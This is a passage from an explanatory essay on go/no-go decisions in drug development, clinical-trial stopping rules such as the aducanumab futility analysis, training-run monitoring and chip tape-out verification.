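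Luck could explain Pfizer's rise from a 15% success rate in Phase II to about 29%, but it is a poor explanation for the further rise to 52%. If 20 companies each put 44 drugs through Phase II, and every drug had a 29% chance of success, the worst of the 20 would have a success rate of about 17% by luck alone. That is close to Pfizer's 15%, and the company could expect to return to 29% without changing anything. But a company with a true rate of 29% would have only about a 1% chance of reaching 52%, even if it tested just 22 drugs.

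Pfizer also changed which drugs it tested. Mullard, who interviewed the company's chief scientific officer, reports that Pfizer halved the number of candidates in trials and concentrated on five areas of medicine. It gave up neuroscience, where drugs fail especially often. A company with 30 drugs that each have a 35% chance of success and 14 neuroscience drugs that each have a 10% chance would raise its average from 27% to 35% by dropping neuroscience, without making any drug more likely to work. Dropping neuroscience may be a sensible business decision, but the higher average isn't evidence that the company's stage-gate decisions improved.

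Large companies buy in many of their drugs too. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of the new drugs they won approval for in 2015–2021 came from outside, mostly from biotech firms. A company that buys in a drug after the drug's riskiest trial can improve its later success rates without making better decisions about its own drugs.

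Schuhmacher and colleagues also compared the number of drugs that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022 with the number that FDA approved. The average approval rate was 14.3%. All three reformers were below it, with AstraZeneca at 13.2%, Pfizer at 11.5% and Lilly at 11.1%. The companies' claims could still be true, because the period includes the bad years before the reforms, and Chorus received only about a tenth of Lilly's spending on early development. The numbers are also small. AstraZeneca had 17 approvals from 129 drugs, so its gap from the average could easily be due to chance. But the study provides no independent evidence that these companies pulled ahead of their rivals.

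Conditions may have improved across the industry. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel and colleagues, 2020) argued that the long decline in new drugs per dollar had ended around 2010. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 50,000 projects and found lower failure rates for phases that began in 2010–2013 than for those that began in the 2000s. The fall in Phase III was not statistically significant, and failure rates in human trials remained above their 1990s levels. Cancer drugs accounted for much of the improvement.

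That recovery is a weak explanation for Pfizer's results. The industry average that Pfizer used as its benchmark fell from 11% in 2015 to 8% in 2019, while Pfizer's own rate rose. Chancellor also found that industry success rates fell over the following decade. Chancellor's rates are not directly comparable with those from Pammolli's team, because the two used different databases and Pammolli's team counted a project as successful only if it reached the next phase within four years. The rise in the number of approvals is clearer, but it has other possible causes, including faster regulatory review and more drugs for small groups of patients.

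Pammolli and colleagues also found that companies dropped failing projects sooner in the 2000s than in the 1990s. However, failure rates were higher in the 2000s. Dropping projects sooner may have saved money, but it did not immediately make the remaining drugs more likely to succeed.

Recent financial measures show no lasting improvement either. The consultancy Deloitte estimates the return that 20 large companies can expect on their late-stage drugs. Its *Be brave, be bold* (2025) reports that the average return stayed between 1.2% and 7.2% a year from 2013 to 2024, with no steady rise, and that the cost of developing a drug reached $2.23 billion. In the 2025 pipeline, one group of drugs, the GLP-1 and GIP treatments for obesity and diabetes, made up 38% of expected revenue. Without them, Deloitte estimates the return at 2.9%, down from 3.8% a year earlier. These returns depend on sales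 forecasts as well as research, so they are a rough test of how well companies choose drugs. But if failing early had transformed the industry's productivity, the returns should show some sign of it by now.

### Human genetics as an early test

The evidence is better for one part of the reforms, choosing drug targets that human genetics supports. For example, some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein less active. If they also have less heart disease, a drug that blocks the protein may protect others. Researchers can learn this from people instead of mice, before they have a drug to test.

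Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drug programmes supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The advantage varied between diseases and was larger when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene.

This comparison covers many companies, so one firm's bad decade or choice of measure cannot explain the result. But the comparison is observational, and genetically supported targets may be more common in diseases that scientists already understand well, which could partly explain the result. The finding also doesn't help with diseases that have no clear genetic cause.

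Genetic evidence also differs from failing fast because it makes the early test more informative, whereas a company can fail fast with a poor test. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues argue that drug companies neglect the predictive validity of their tests.

BioCentury raised a related doubt about AstraZeneca's results, which mostly concerned well-established targets and conventional types of drug. A checklist that requires strong evidence about the target will favour biology that scientists already understand. It may work less well for new ideas, for which evidence is thin whether or not they are right.

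### What failing early costs

In the 2000s, Lilly had a drug candidate, called 4AB in a Harvard Business Review article, that looked promising for certain neurological disorders. Lilly dropped it before human trials because similar compounds had affected patients' vision. Managers later asked Chorus to reassess it. The unit found a new biomarker, ran several small trials and concluded that 4AB did not harm vision and would probably help patients. By 2008, the drug was in late Phase II trials with encouraging early results. According to the same article, Prozac, which became one of the industry's best-selling drugs, was nearly cancelled because the right experiments had not been run.

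Nobody knows how common such mistakes are, because they come to light only when somebody tries the drug again. A company could estimate its rate of false stops by retesting a random sample of rejected drugs. But each retest might cost millions of dollars and would expose patients to a drug that the company expects to fail.

A rising success rate can hide this loss, as with the stricter Phase II described earlier. In the last row of the table of hypothetical tests, the Phase II success rate rises from 29% to 41% while approvals fall by 30%. IQVIA advises drug companies not to maximise their overall success rate and calls failure "a necessary evil".

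A few drugs also earn far more than the rest. AbbVie had the lowest success rate of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%. Yet it owned Humira, an arthritis treatment with total sales of nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. This contrast arises partly because the study counted only a drug's first approval, while AbbVie won approval for Humira in many diseases. But if a stricter gate had improved AbbVie's success rate and rejected Humira, it would have been a disaster for the company.

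Testing first and preparing later also takes time. Suppose it costs $10 million to get a drug ready for mass production, and one drug in eight succeeds. Preparing all eight at the start costs $80 million per success, while waiting for proof of concept and preparing only the successful one costs $10 million. Waiting saves $70 million, but if it delays the successful drug by a year, the company may lose more than that in sales.

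Even a good early trial cannot prevent every late failure. Filipova and colleagues cite a breakdown of late-stage failures in which 57% were due to lack of efficacy, 17% to safety and 22% to commercial reasons. A proof-of-concept trial can show signs of poor efficacy and sometimes of safety problems, but it is little help in predicting whether a competitor will get to market first or the company will change its strategy.

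### Why weak projects survive

Lilly made the opposite mistake with another drug, which Harvard Business Review calls X32. It began developing the drug to treat psychosis in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that very little of it reached the central nervous system, probably too little to work. The team argued that tiny amounts might be enough and kept going. In 2006, after five years without a clear answer, managers handed X32 to Chorus, which took seven months to show that it had no benefit.

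The team may well have believed its argument. People who have spent years on a drug tend to look for evidence that they were right. Optibrium, which makes drug-discovery software, warns that people keep making such mistakes even when they know about them in theory. Roy Vagelos, a former chief executive of Merck, said that some researchers were so afraid of failure that they avoided the one experiment that would settle the question.

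Pay and promotion can make this worse. Suppose a Phase III programme costs $255 million, a success is worth $1 billion, and the chance of success is 10%. The company should stop, because it can expect to lose $155 million by continuing. But a project leader whose bonus depends on starting Phase III is paid even if the drug later fails, and may lose both the bonus and the team by recommending a stop. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck and colleagues, 2015) similarly argues that companies reward people more for moving projects forward than for finding out the truth about them.

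Stricter gates do not necessarily solve this. A Harvard Business Review article describes a chemicals company that introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and firm deadlines, but its failure rate stayed the same. Skilled advocates still produced the numbers they needed to get their projects through. According to the article, productivity improved after the company began hiring different kinds of people for early and late development. The article does not name the company or quantify the improvement.

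Chorus separated the people who judged a drug from those who would benefit if it continued. Its scientists worked on several drugs at once and could not follow any of them into later development, so they would not lose their jobs over a negative result or gain a bigger project from a positive one. Rewarding people for every project they stop would instead bias them toward stopping projects, and more drugs like 4AB would remain undeveloped.

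## When should a trial be stopped before it ends?

The gates described so far come between trials. A sponsor can also end a trial while it is running if the drug is harming patients, clearly working, or unlikely to show a benefit. Stopping early saves money and can spare patients an inferior treatment. But interim results are less reliable than they look, and a researcher who checks them often enough will probably find a reason to stop.

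### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers often summarise the comparison between a drug and a placebo as a Z statistic, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, how much that difference would vary by chance). If the drug has no effect, Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers call such a result statistically significant. The 5% applies to a single test, and the chance of a false positive is higher if someone tests the data repeatedly and stops at the first significant result.

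Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false positive when two treatments are equally good:

| Equally spaced looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five separate trials would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks at the same trial produce one less often because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. The chance still rises with every look and reaches 100% with unlimited looks.

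Early results also vary the most. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial in which both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. About 40% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients had succeeded in one group and 29 of 143 in the other, a significant difference. The gap was still 16 patients at the end, but it was no longer significant because the groups were much larger.

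When Pocock surveyed researchers running 40 cancer trials, 33 said they had analysed results while the trial was in progress. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Stricter thresholds for early looks

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the chance of a false positive over the whole trial at about 5%. The table gives three well-known sets of thresholds for a trial with five equally spaced looks. The trial stops if Z goes above the threshold or below its negative.

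| Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.29 |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.29 |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.29 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's threshold is the same at every look, which makes early stopping relatively easy but the final test much stricter than usual. Pocock's example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, in which 34% of patients responded to one and 53% to the other. That difference would have been significant in a trial with a single test, because its p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good) was about 0.04. With five looks, the p-value has to be below 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

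The O'Brien–Fleming threshold is 2.04 ÷ √t, where t is the share of the data collected so far, so a trial can stop at the first look only if the effect is very large, but the final threshold is close to the usual 1.96. To keep a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, a trial with five looks must plan for about 21% more patients under Pocock's rule, but only about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's.

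Both methods assume that the looks are equally spaced. In practice, a committee may have to meet on a fixed date, whatever share of the data has arrived. Lan and DeMets solved this problem in 1983 by treating the 5% as a budget, called alpha, that a trial spends as data accumulate. The researchers choose a spending function in advance, and it determines how much of the budget the trial may have used by any point. Two common choices are

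Pocock-type: 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

O'Brien–Fleming-type: 4 × [1 − Φ(2.24 ÷ √t)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Halfway through, the first function has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the second only 0.3. Under the second, a first look at exactly 50% of the data requires a Z of 2.96. If the committee meets when 53% of the data are in, the threshold becomes 2.87, and later thresholds adjust to whatever remains of the budget. The schedule can change, but not because of the results. If a committee adds a look because the drug seems promising, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

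The choice of stopping boundary can decide whether a trial ends early. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal for stroke that stopped after 174 of its 690 planned patients had completed follow-up. The result had a Z-score of about 2.9, above the trial's threshold of about 2.2 at that point. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required more than 4, so the trial would have continued.

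### Who sees the interim results

In large trials, an independent committee usually reviews the interim data. Its members are typically doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial, and they recommend whether it should continue. The sponsor makes the final decision but normally doesn't see the results by treatment group until the committee recommends stopping.

This secrecy protects the rest of the trial. Pocock warned that researchers who see interim results may behave differently, especially if a difference looks interesting but isn't yet significant. A doctor who believes the new drug is better may be reluctant to enrol a patient who could get the placebo. A sponsor who has seen the results could change the main outcome to one on which the drug is doing better, so even a well-meant change would be suspect.

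The arrangement also keeps the decision away from people who have spent years on the drug, much as Lilly's Chorus unit did. But if the sponsor writes a poor rule, an independent committee may apply it faithfully and still stop a trial that should have continued.

### The chance that a trial will still succeed

Futility rules often use conditional power, the probability that the final result will be significant given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients.

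Suppose a trial has collected a share t of its data and currently has a Z statistic of Z. Those data contribute Z√t to the final Z. The remaining data will contribute an uncertain amount, with a mean of θ(1 − t) and a standard deviation of √(1 − t). Here θ is the average final Z that the drug would produce if the assumed effect were real. The trial succeeds if the two contributions add up to at least 1.96, so

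conditional power = 1 − Φ[(1.96 − Z√t − θ(1 − t)) ÷ √(1 − t)].

Suppose a trial is halfway through with a Z of 0.5. The first half contributes 0.35 to the final Z, so the second half must contribute at least 1.61 to reach 1.96. If the current trend continues, the second half will add 0.35 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Reaching 1.61 would take a result 1.77 standard deviations above that average, which has a probability of about 4%.

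But the trend at this point is only a rough estimate. If the designers gave the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the drug has the effect they assumed, θ is 3.24. With that effect, the second half would add 1.62 on average, which is just enough.

| Assumption about the remaining patients | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The drug has no effect | 1% |
| The current trend continues | 4% |
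| Average over plausible effects, given the data so far | 11% |
| The drug has the effect assumed in the design | 51% |

The third row shows predictive power, which is the average of conditional power over every possible effect, with more weight given to effects that fit the data better. The 11% assumes no prior opinion about the drug, and an optimistic prior would raise it.

According to Ciolino and colleagues, trials are typically considered futile when conditional or predictive power falls below a threshold between 10 and 20%. The example trial would stop under a 20% rule that assumed the current trend would continue, but not under one that assumed the original effect. A rule to stop if conditional power is below 20% is therefore incomplete unless the protocol also specifies which effect to assume.

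The 20% rule with the current trend stops any trial whose Z is below 0.97 at the halfway point. It would end 83% of trials of useless drugs, and each of those would need only half the planned patients. It would also end 9% of trials of drugs that have the assumed effect. About half of that 9% would have failed anyway, so the rule lowers the trial's power from 90% to about 85%. Whether the savings are worth these false stops depends on the value of an effective drug and the cost of finding another candidate.

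Emerson (2022), in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, argues that the same threshold should not apply at every interim analysis. The futility boundary that Emerson often recommends corresponds to a conditional power of 1.5% halfway through a trial but 14% at three-quarters, because the earlier trend is much less certain. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a blood cancer trial and found that, with two-thirds of the data in, a Pocock-type rule would have stopped the trial for futility, while an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule would have let it continue.

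A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. A binding rule prevents some false positives, because it stops the trial of a useless drug that does badly at first but would later have looked good by luck. In the example, the rule removes nearly a fifth of false positives, so the designers could lower the final threshold slightly and still meet the usual limit. But if the sponsor then ignored the rule, false positives would exceed that limit. With a non-binding rule, the designers set the final threshold as if there were no futility rule, which leaves the committee and sponsor free to overrule the futility rule.

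SHINE, a trial of intensive blood sugar control after strokes, had a non-binding stopping rule and four planned interim analyses. The researchers stopped it after the fourth, when 1,151 of the planned 1,400 patients had enrolled. Good outcomes were about equally common with intensive treatment (20.5%) and standard treatment (21.6%).

### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute over a futility rule concerns aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid plaques (protein deposits) from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The drug company Biogen tested it in two identically designed Phase III trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. In each trial, Biogen gave about 1,640 patients a high dose, a low dose or a placebo, and measured their decline over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale.

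*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials' futility rule. The interim analysis would take place once about half of the patients had had time to complete the trial. Biogen would consider the trials futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. Statisticians would predict the remaining results from the average effect across the two trials, assuming that identical trials would have similar effects.

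The analysis used data up to December 2018. Outside statisticians ran it and an independent committee reviewed it. The results met the rule for stopping, and the committee recommended it. On 21 March 2019, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that they were ending both trials (Biogen, 2019).

But the drug did not have similar effects in the two trials. At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The average was close to zero, so in forecasting EMERGE the researchers assumed that the drug would do almost nothing for the remaining patients. When they later predicted each trial from its own data, conditional power for the high dose was 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, and the trials would have continued under that method.

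Patients had also kept attending until the announcement, and their results were not in the interim analysis. The final dataset had 65% more observations:

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Interim difference in decline | 18% less | 15% more |
| Conditional power, using each trial's own data | 59% | 0% |
| Final difference in decline | 22% less | 2% more |
| Final difference in points | −0.39 | +0.03 |
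| Final p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

In October 2019, Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all. NeurologyLive quotes the company as saying that "the result of the futility analysis was incorrect".

Biogen attributed the trials' different results to the dose. In March 2017, partway through the trials, it had raised the target dose from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram for carriers of a gene variant called ApoE4, who made up about two-thirds of the patients. EMERGE had started a month after the other trial and enrolled more of its patients after the change, so more of them received the higher dose.

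If that explanation is right, the futility rule had a second flaw. It used early patients' results to predict those of later patients who were getting a different treatment. Emerson argues that Biogen should have dropped the futility analysis once it changed the dose. Biogen could also have examined the extra data before accepting the committee's recommendation, since the rule was non-binding.

Emerson found two versions of the rule as well. Under one, the trials were futile if there was less than a 20% chance that both would succeed. Under the other, they were futile only if each had less than a 20% chance of success. The trials' chances were 59% and 0%, so they would have been stopped under the first version and continued under the second.

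None of this shows that the drug worked. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that Tristan Massie, a statistician at FDA, suggested the apparent benefit could have come from the placebo group doing worse by chance. After the dose change, patients in EMERGE's high-dose group declined about as fast as before, while the placebo group's average decline rose from 1.51 to 1.75 points. About a third of high-dose patients also had brain swelling on scans, and the resulting pauses in treatment may have revealed that they were on the drug. Biogen replied that its own analyses found little effect from either problem.

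A simple average of the two final results gives a benefit of 0.18 points, which could easily be due to chance. Choosing the better of two trials after seeing the results also roughly doubles the risk of a false positive. Emerson sat on the FDA advisory committee that considered these arguments in November 2020, and none of its 11 members voted in favour of the drug.

FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on a proxy for patient benefit. In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Cavazzoni, who directed FDA's drug centre, explained that the drug clearly reduced amyloid plaque and that this was "reasonably likely" to help patients. Cavazzoni acknowledged that the advisory committee had not discussed accelerated approval. The drug had also cleared plaque in ENGAGE without slowing patients' decline,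 which weakens the argument. Medical Xpress (2024) cites a congressional report that FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval and approved the drug after a three-week review.

The drug, sold as Aduhelm, was a commercial failure. Biogen first charged $56,000 a year, then halved the price. In April 2022, Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, limited coverage to patients in trials. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month, according to EMA's *Aduhelm*. In January 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial that FDA had required to confirm its benefit. The company said it wanted to concentrate on a newer Alzheimer's drug, Leqembi, and that safety and efficacy were not the reasons for the decision.

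The futility stop left the main question, whether the drug worked, unanswered. Almost half of EMERGE's patients had no results at 78 weeks, and Biogen could not simply resume the trial because patients had stopped taking the drug. The stop also ended a smaller trial of how to manage the brain swelling, according to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease*. Finishing the two large trials would have cost more but provided better evidence.

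### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

When a trial stops early because its results are unusually good, those results are probably due in part to luck. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials that addressed the same questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If the completed trials showed that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with few deaths or other outcome events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

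Statisticians replied that the comparison was unfair. Removing the luckiest trials leaves completed trials that are unlucky on average, so the gap between the two groups exaggerates the error in the stopped trials.

Both sides can be right, as a calculation shows. Suppose many trials test drugs that have exactly the effect their designers assumed. Each trial has 90% power and one look halfway through, with an O'Brien–Fleming-type threshold of 2.96. About 25% of the trials stop at that look, and they overstate the effect by an average of 55%. The rest understate it by about 9%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the stopped trials overstate the effect by 71%. But averaging all the trials, weighted by length, cancels the errors exactly.

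Anyone who combines all the evidence on a treatment should therefore include trials that stopped early. A doctor or regulator with only one such trial should expect the true benefit to be smaller than the trial's estimate. This matters most when the drug has serious side effects, since a moderate benefit may not outweigh them. The Brazilian stroke trial's estimate hardly changed after the decision to stop, but that is weak reassurance, because 174 of the 221 patients in the final analysis were also in the interim analysis.

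### Testing several treatments in one trial

Stopping rules are especially useful when a trial tests several treatments at once. Four separate trials, each with 100 patients on a drug and 100 on placebo, need 800 patients, while one trial of all four drugs with a shared placebo group needs 500. A platform trial extends this design by running indefinitely, dropping treatments that do badly and adding new ones.

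STAMPEDE, a British-led trial in prostate cancer, began in 2005 with five experimental treatments and one control group. To succeed, a treatment had to help patients live longer, but the researchers could drop it early if it did not delay the cancer's progress, which they could measure sooner. In 2011 they stopped assigning new patients to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, because it was not doing enough to delay the disease. The trial later showed that two other drugs, docetaxel and abiraterone, extended survival.

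The RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 to test treatments for patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in Britain. By June, its researchers had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. They had also found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths, by about a third among patients on ventilators.

The HEALEY platform tests drugs for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* (Cho, Sorets and colleagues, 2025) uses HEALEY's costs to model a trial of 20 drugs in batches of four. In the model, the platform costs $2.3 million to build, and each batch costs $6.9 million in shared expenses plus $19.5 million per drug. Shared expenses are only about 8% of a batch's cost, so testing each drug is still expensive on a platform.

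Cho and colleagues cite a simulation in which a platform trial reached decisions 76% sooner and cost 37% less than ten trials run one after another. Much of the time saving comes from testing the drugs in parallel, which separate trials could also do with enough patients and money.

Testing drugs in the same trial can also make their results correlated. If the shared placebo group happens to do badly, every drug looks better. Similar drugs may also fail for the same reason. Cho and colleagues give each drug a 15% chance of success, so if the results were independent, all 20 would fail only 4% of the time. With the correlations they assume, all 20 fail in 22% of simulations. Several of the researchers work at the hospital that runs HEALEY, and the paper proposes a fund to pay for such trials, but the 22% figure makes that fund look riskier to investors.

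### Current guidance

Regulators now accept many such designs as long as researchers plan them in advance. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulators' standards, endorsed a draft of *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). Eglovitch (2025) reports in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* that the draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on accumulating data. This definition can cover a futility rule, but not an improvised change of dose.

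The draft, known as E20, also covers false positives, accurate estimates of the benefit and the trial's integrity. Drug companies broadly welcomed it but objected to having to justify an adaptive design in more detail than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (January 2026) covers methods that start with a prior estimate of a drug's effect and update it as data arrive. Under the draft, sponsors can use Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion and can borrow information from earlier trials. FDA expects the methods to be especially useful in trials for rare diseases and children's medicines, which have few patients to enrol.

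Bayesian methods don't remove the problem of repeated looks at the data. If researchers start with no prior opinion and declare success as soon as there is a 97.5% probability that the drug helps, that is the same as stopping when Z reaches 1.96. A useless drug would then succeed about 7% of the time with five looks, instead of 2.5% with one look. FDA's guidance therefore covers how sponsors should set criteria for success and check how often a design would lead to the wrong conclusion.

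### Watching a training run

An AI lab can watch a training run continuously, so it has even more chances than a drug company to react to a meaningless fluctuation. As in clinical trials, the lab can write down before seeing the data what would end the run and when it will make that judgment. Engineers still need to watch constantly for crashes and unstable training, just as doctors watch for side effects between planned analyses. Those faults need an urgent decision, but a disappointing trend can wait for the next planned review.

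Random noise is a much smaller problem for a training loss than for a trial, because the loss is averaged over a very large number of predictions. In the aducanumab trials, the standard error of the difference between groups was about 0.15 points, compared with a hoped-for benefit of 0.5. If the loss on a single token had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a step with 4 million tokens would have a standard error of about 0.0015 nats, and the average over 100 steps would have one of about 0.00015. Losses on tokens from the same document are correlated, so the real error would be larger, but still small compared with a meaningful difference of 0.01 nats.

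Test scores are noisier, and labs often have dozens of them. If a team checks one score at 20 checkpoints, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Pocock's warning applies fully here. A stopping rule that requires a clear decline on several scores chosen in advance would be safer than one based on whichever score looks worst.

Conditional power also has a counterpart in training runs, the probability that the finished model will reach its target given the curve so far. Like the forecast for EMERGE, this forecast can mislead if the team changes the run halfway through. New data, a different learning rate or a stability fix like the one Marin added to its 32-billion-parameter model can make the earlier part of the curve a poor guide to the rest. After such a change, the team should revise the forecast, and any stopping rule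 that depends on it, before looking at the new results. A mistaken stop is easier to undo than Biogen's was, because the lab can resume from a checkpoint if the chips are still available.

It is harder to tell whether early loss predicts how useful the finished model will be. STAMPEDE's researchers accepted slower cancer progression as a reason to keep testing a drug, but not as proof that it worked. A lab could treat loss similarly, stopping a run whose loss is far worse than forecast but not taking a good loss as proof that the model will be useful. Even that rule can fail when the loss is only slightly worse. In the earlier comparison of Muon and AdamW, the models with the higher loss sometimes did better after fine-tuning, and checking the loss more often would not have revealed this.

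## How is a chip design cleared for manufacture, and why do most need a second try?

Chip designers have much less room to correct a mistake than a drug sponsor, who can stop a trial halfway, or an AI lab, which can go back to a checkpoint. At tape-out, they send a finished design to a factory, which uses it to make a set of masks that work like stencils, each printing part of the chip's pattern. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of how people and AI find faults in circuits, describes tape-out as "final and irreversible". Engineers can edit the design like software before tape-out, but correcting the hardware afterwards takes a respin, meaning new masks and another round of manufacture.

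Most chip projects have to revise the design and manufacture it again at least once. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on chips with fixed circuits reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version could go into production.

### From specification to sign-off

A project starts with a specification of what the chip must do. Designers then write the chip's logic as code in a hardware language, describing what each part does at every tick of the clock. Verification, which checks that the code meets the specification, takes roughly half of project time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey summary on Siemens' training site.

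Most of this checking is simulation. A program feeds the design inputs, some written by hand and some random, and compares the outputs with the expected results. The program can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ of them, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

Formal proof avoids that problem by showing mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, for example that two units can never write to the same memory location at once. According to *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure* (2026), such proofs work for narrow properties but become impractical for a whole chip.

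Engineers also load the design onto an emulator or onto reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, which imitate the new chip fast enough to run real software. For a chip that will run at 2 billion cycles a second, a simulator running at 1,000 cycles a second needs 23 days to reproduce one second of operation, while an emulator running at a million needs about half an hour. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course in which students use an FPGA to check that the chip starts up and works with its software, because parts that pass in simulation may still not form a working chip.

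Software then turns the logic into a physical layout of transistors and wires. Engineers check that signals arrive before the next clock tick across the expected range of temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variation. They also check that the layout follows the factory's rules, such as minimum distances between wires, and still matches the intended circuit. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) lists many such checks and states that its own tests, which covered only the logic, are no evidence that the chip could be manufactured.

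Sign-off is the last gate before a chip design goes to manufacture. *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* sets out the criteria used by OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips. At the "final release" milestone, every block of the chip must have reached the highest design and verification stages. After that, even a bug fix needs an engineering change order, a controlled patch to the nearly finished design. At the next milestone, all approved patches must be in place, and any later patch delays tape-out. The team then completes a readiness checklist. These rules protect work already checked by making late changes steadily harder to justify.

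The decision may still be uncomfortable. In Design & Reuse's *Are We Ready to Tape Out?* (2026), the design-services firm SignOff Semiconductors describes a typical meeting a few weeks before the tape-out date. The company has booked its slot at the factory, and a senior manager asks whether the chip is ready. The honest answer is usually "yes, but", followed by a list of small problems that nobody is clearly responsible for. The firm sells help with such problems, so it has an interest in stressing them, but the booked slot does put pressure on the people deciding, because a "hold" verdict is expensive.

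### Why full coverage does not mean a correct chip

Verification teams measure their progress by coverage, the share of items on a list that their tests have exercised. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025) distinguishes structural coverage, which measures how much of the design's code the tests have run, from functional coverage, which measures how much of the specified behaviour they have exercised. People usually write the list for functional coverage by hand.

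Suppose a chip contains a queue that holds 16 items. The team lists four situations to test: the queue is empty, it is full, something tries to add an item when it is full, and one item enters as another leaves. Functional coverage reaches 100% once the tests have produced all four. But if nobody listed a reset while the queue is full, the team may never test that case.

The tests can also produce a situation without checking the result properly. For example, a test might fill a queue as planned but miss that the queue then returns its items in the wrong order. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (2026) reports that an AI-driven tool reached 100% coverage in all 12 logged runs. The researchers used separate checkers to see whether the data was right, but the checkers also had faults, so runs from before they were repaired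 are evidence only of coverage.

Coverage also doesn't help much if the specification is ambiguous. SignOff Semiconductors describes designers and testers who interpret the same line about reset behaviour differently, and the mismatch shows up only months later, in the manufactured chip. The firm recommends that engineers from every discipline attend the specification review.

Teams sometimes raise their coverage by excusing items from testing. In *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, such waivers raised code coverage from 88% to 95% and coverage of one type of control logic from 71% to 100%. A waiver can be reasonable, because no test can reach a state that the design never enters. But a later design change may make that state reachable, and SignOff Semiconductors finds that teams often fail to review old waivers.

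Very experienced companies also miss bugs. *ISAAC* (2025) counts more than 2,600 published errata, or known faults, across Intel's and AMD's processor families. Many involve rare sequences of events that the companies had not thoroughly tested before manufacture. The companies still sold these processors, so a chip doesn't have to be entirely correct to be good enough to sell.

### What new masks cost

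Chip factories generally don't publish mask prices, so the available figures are estimates. Those in the table come from AMD's chief technology officer in 2016, as quoted in lecture slides by Baas, and from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022). The labels in nanometres (nm) name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

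| Generation | Full mask set, 2016 estimate | Full mask set, 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 28 nm | $2 million | More than $1 million |
| 14/16 nm | $4 million | |
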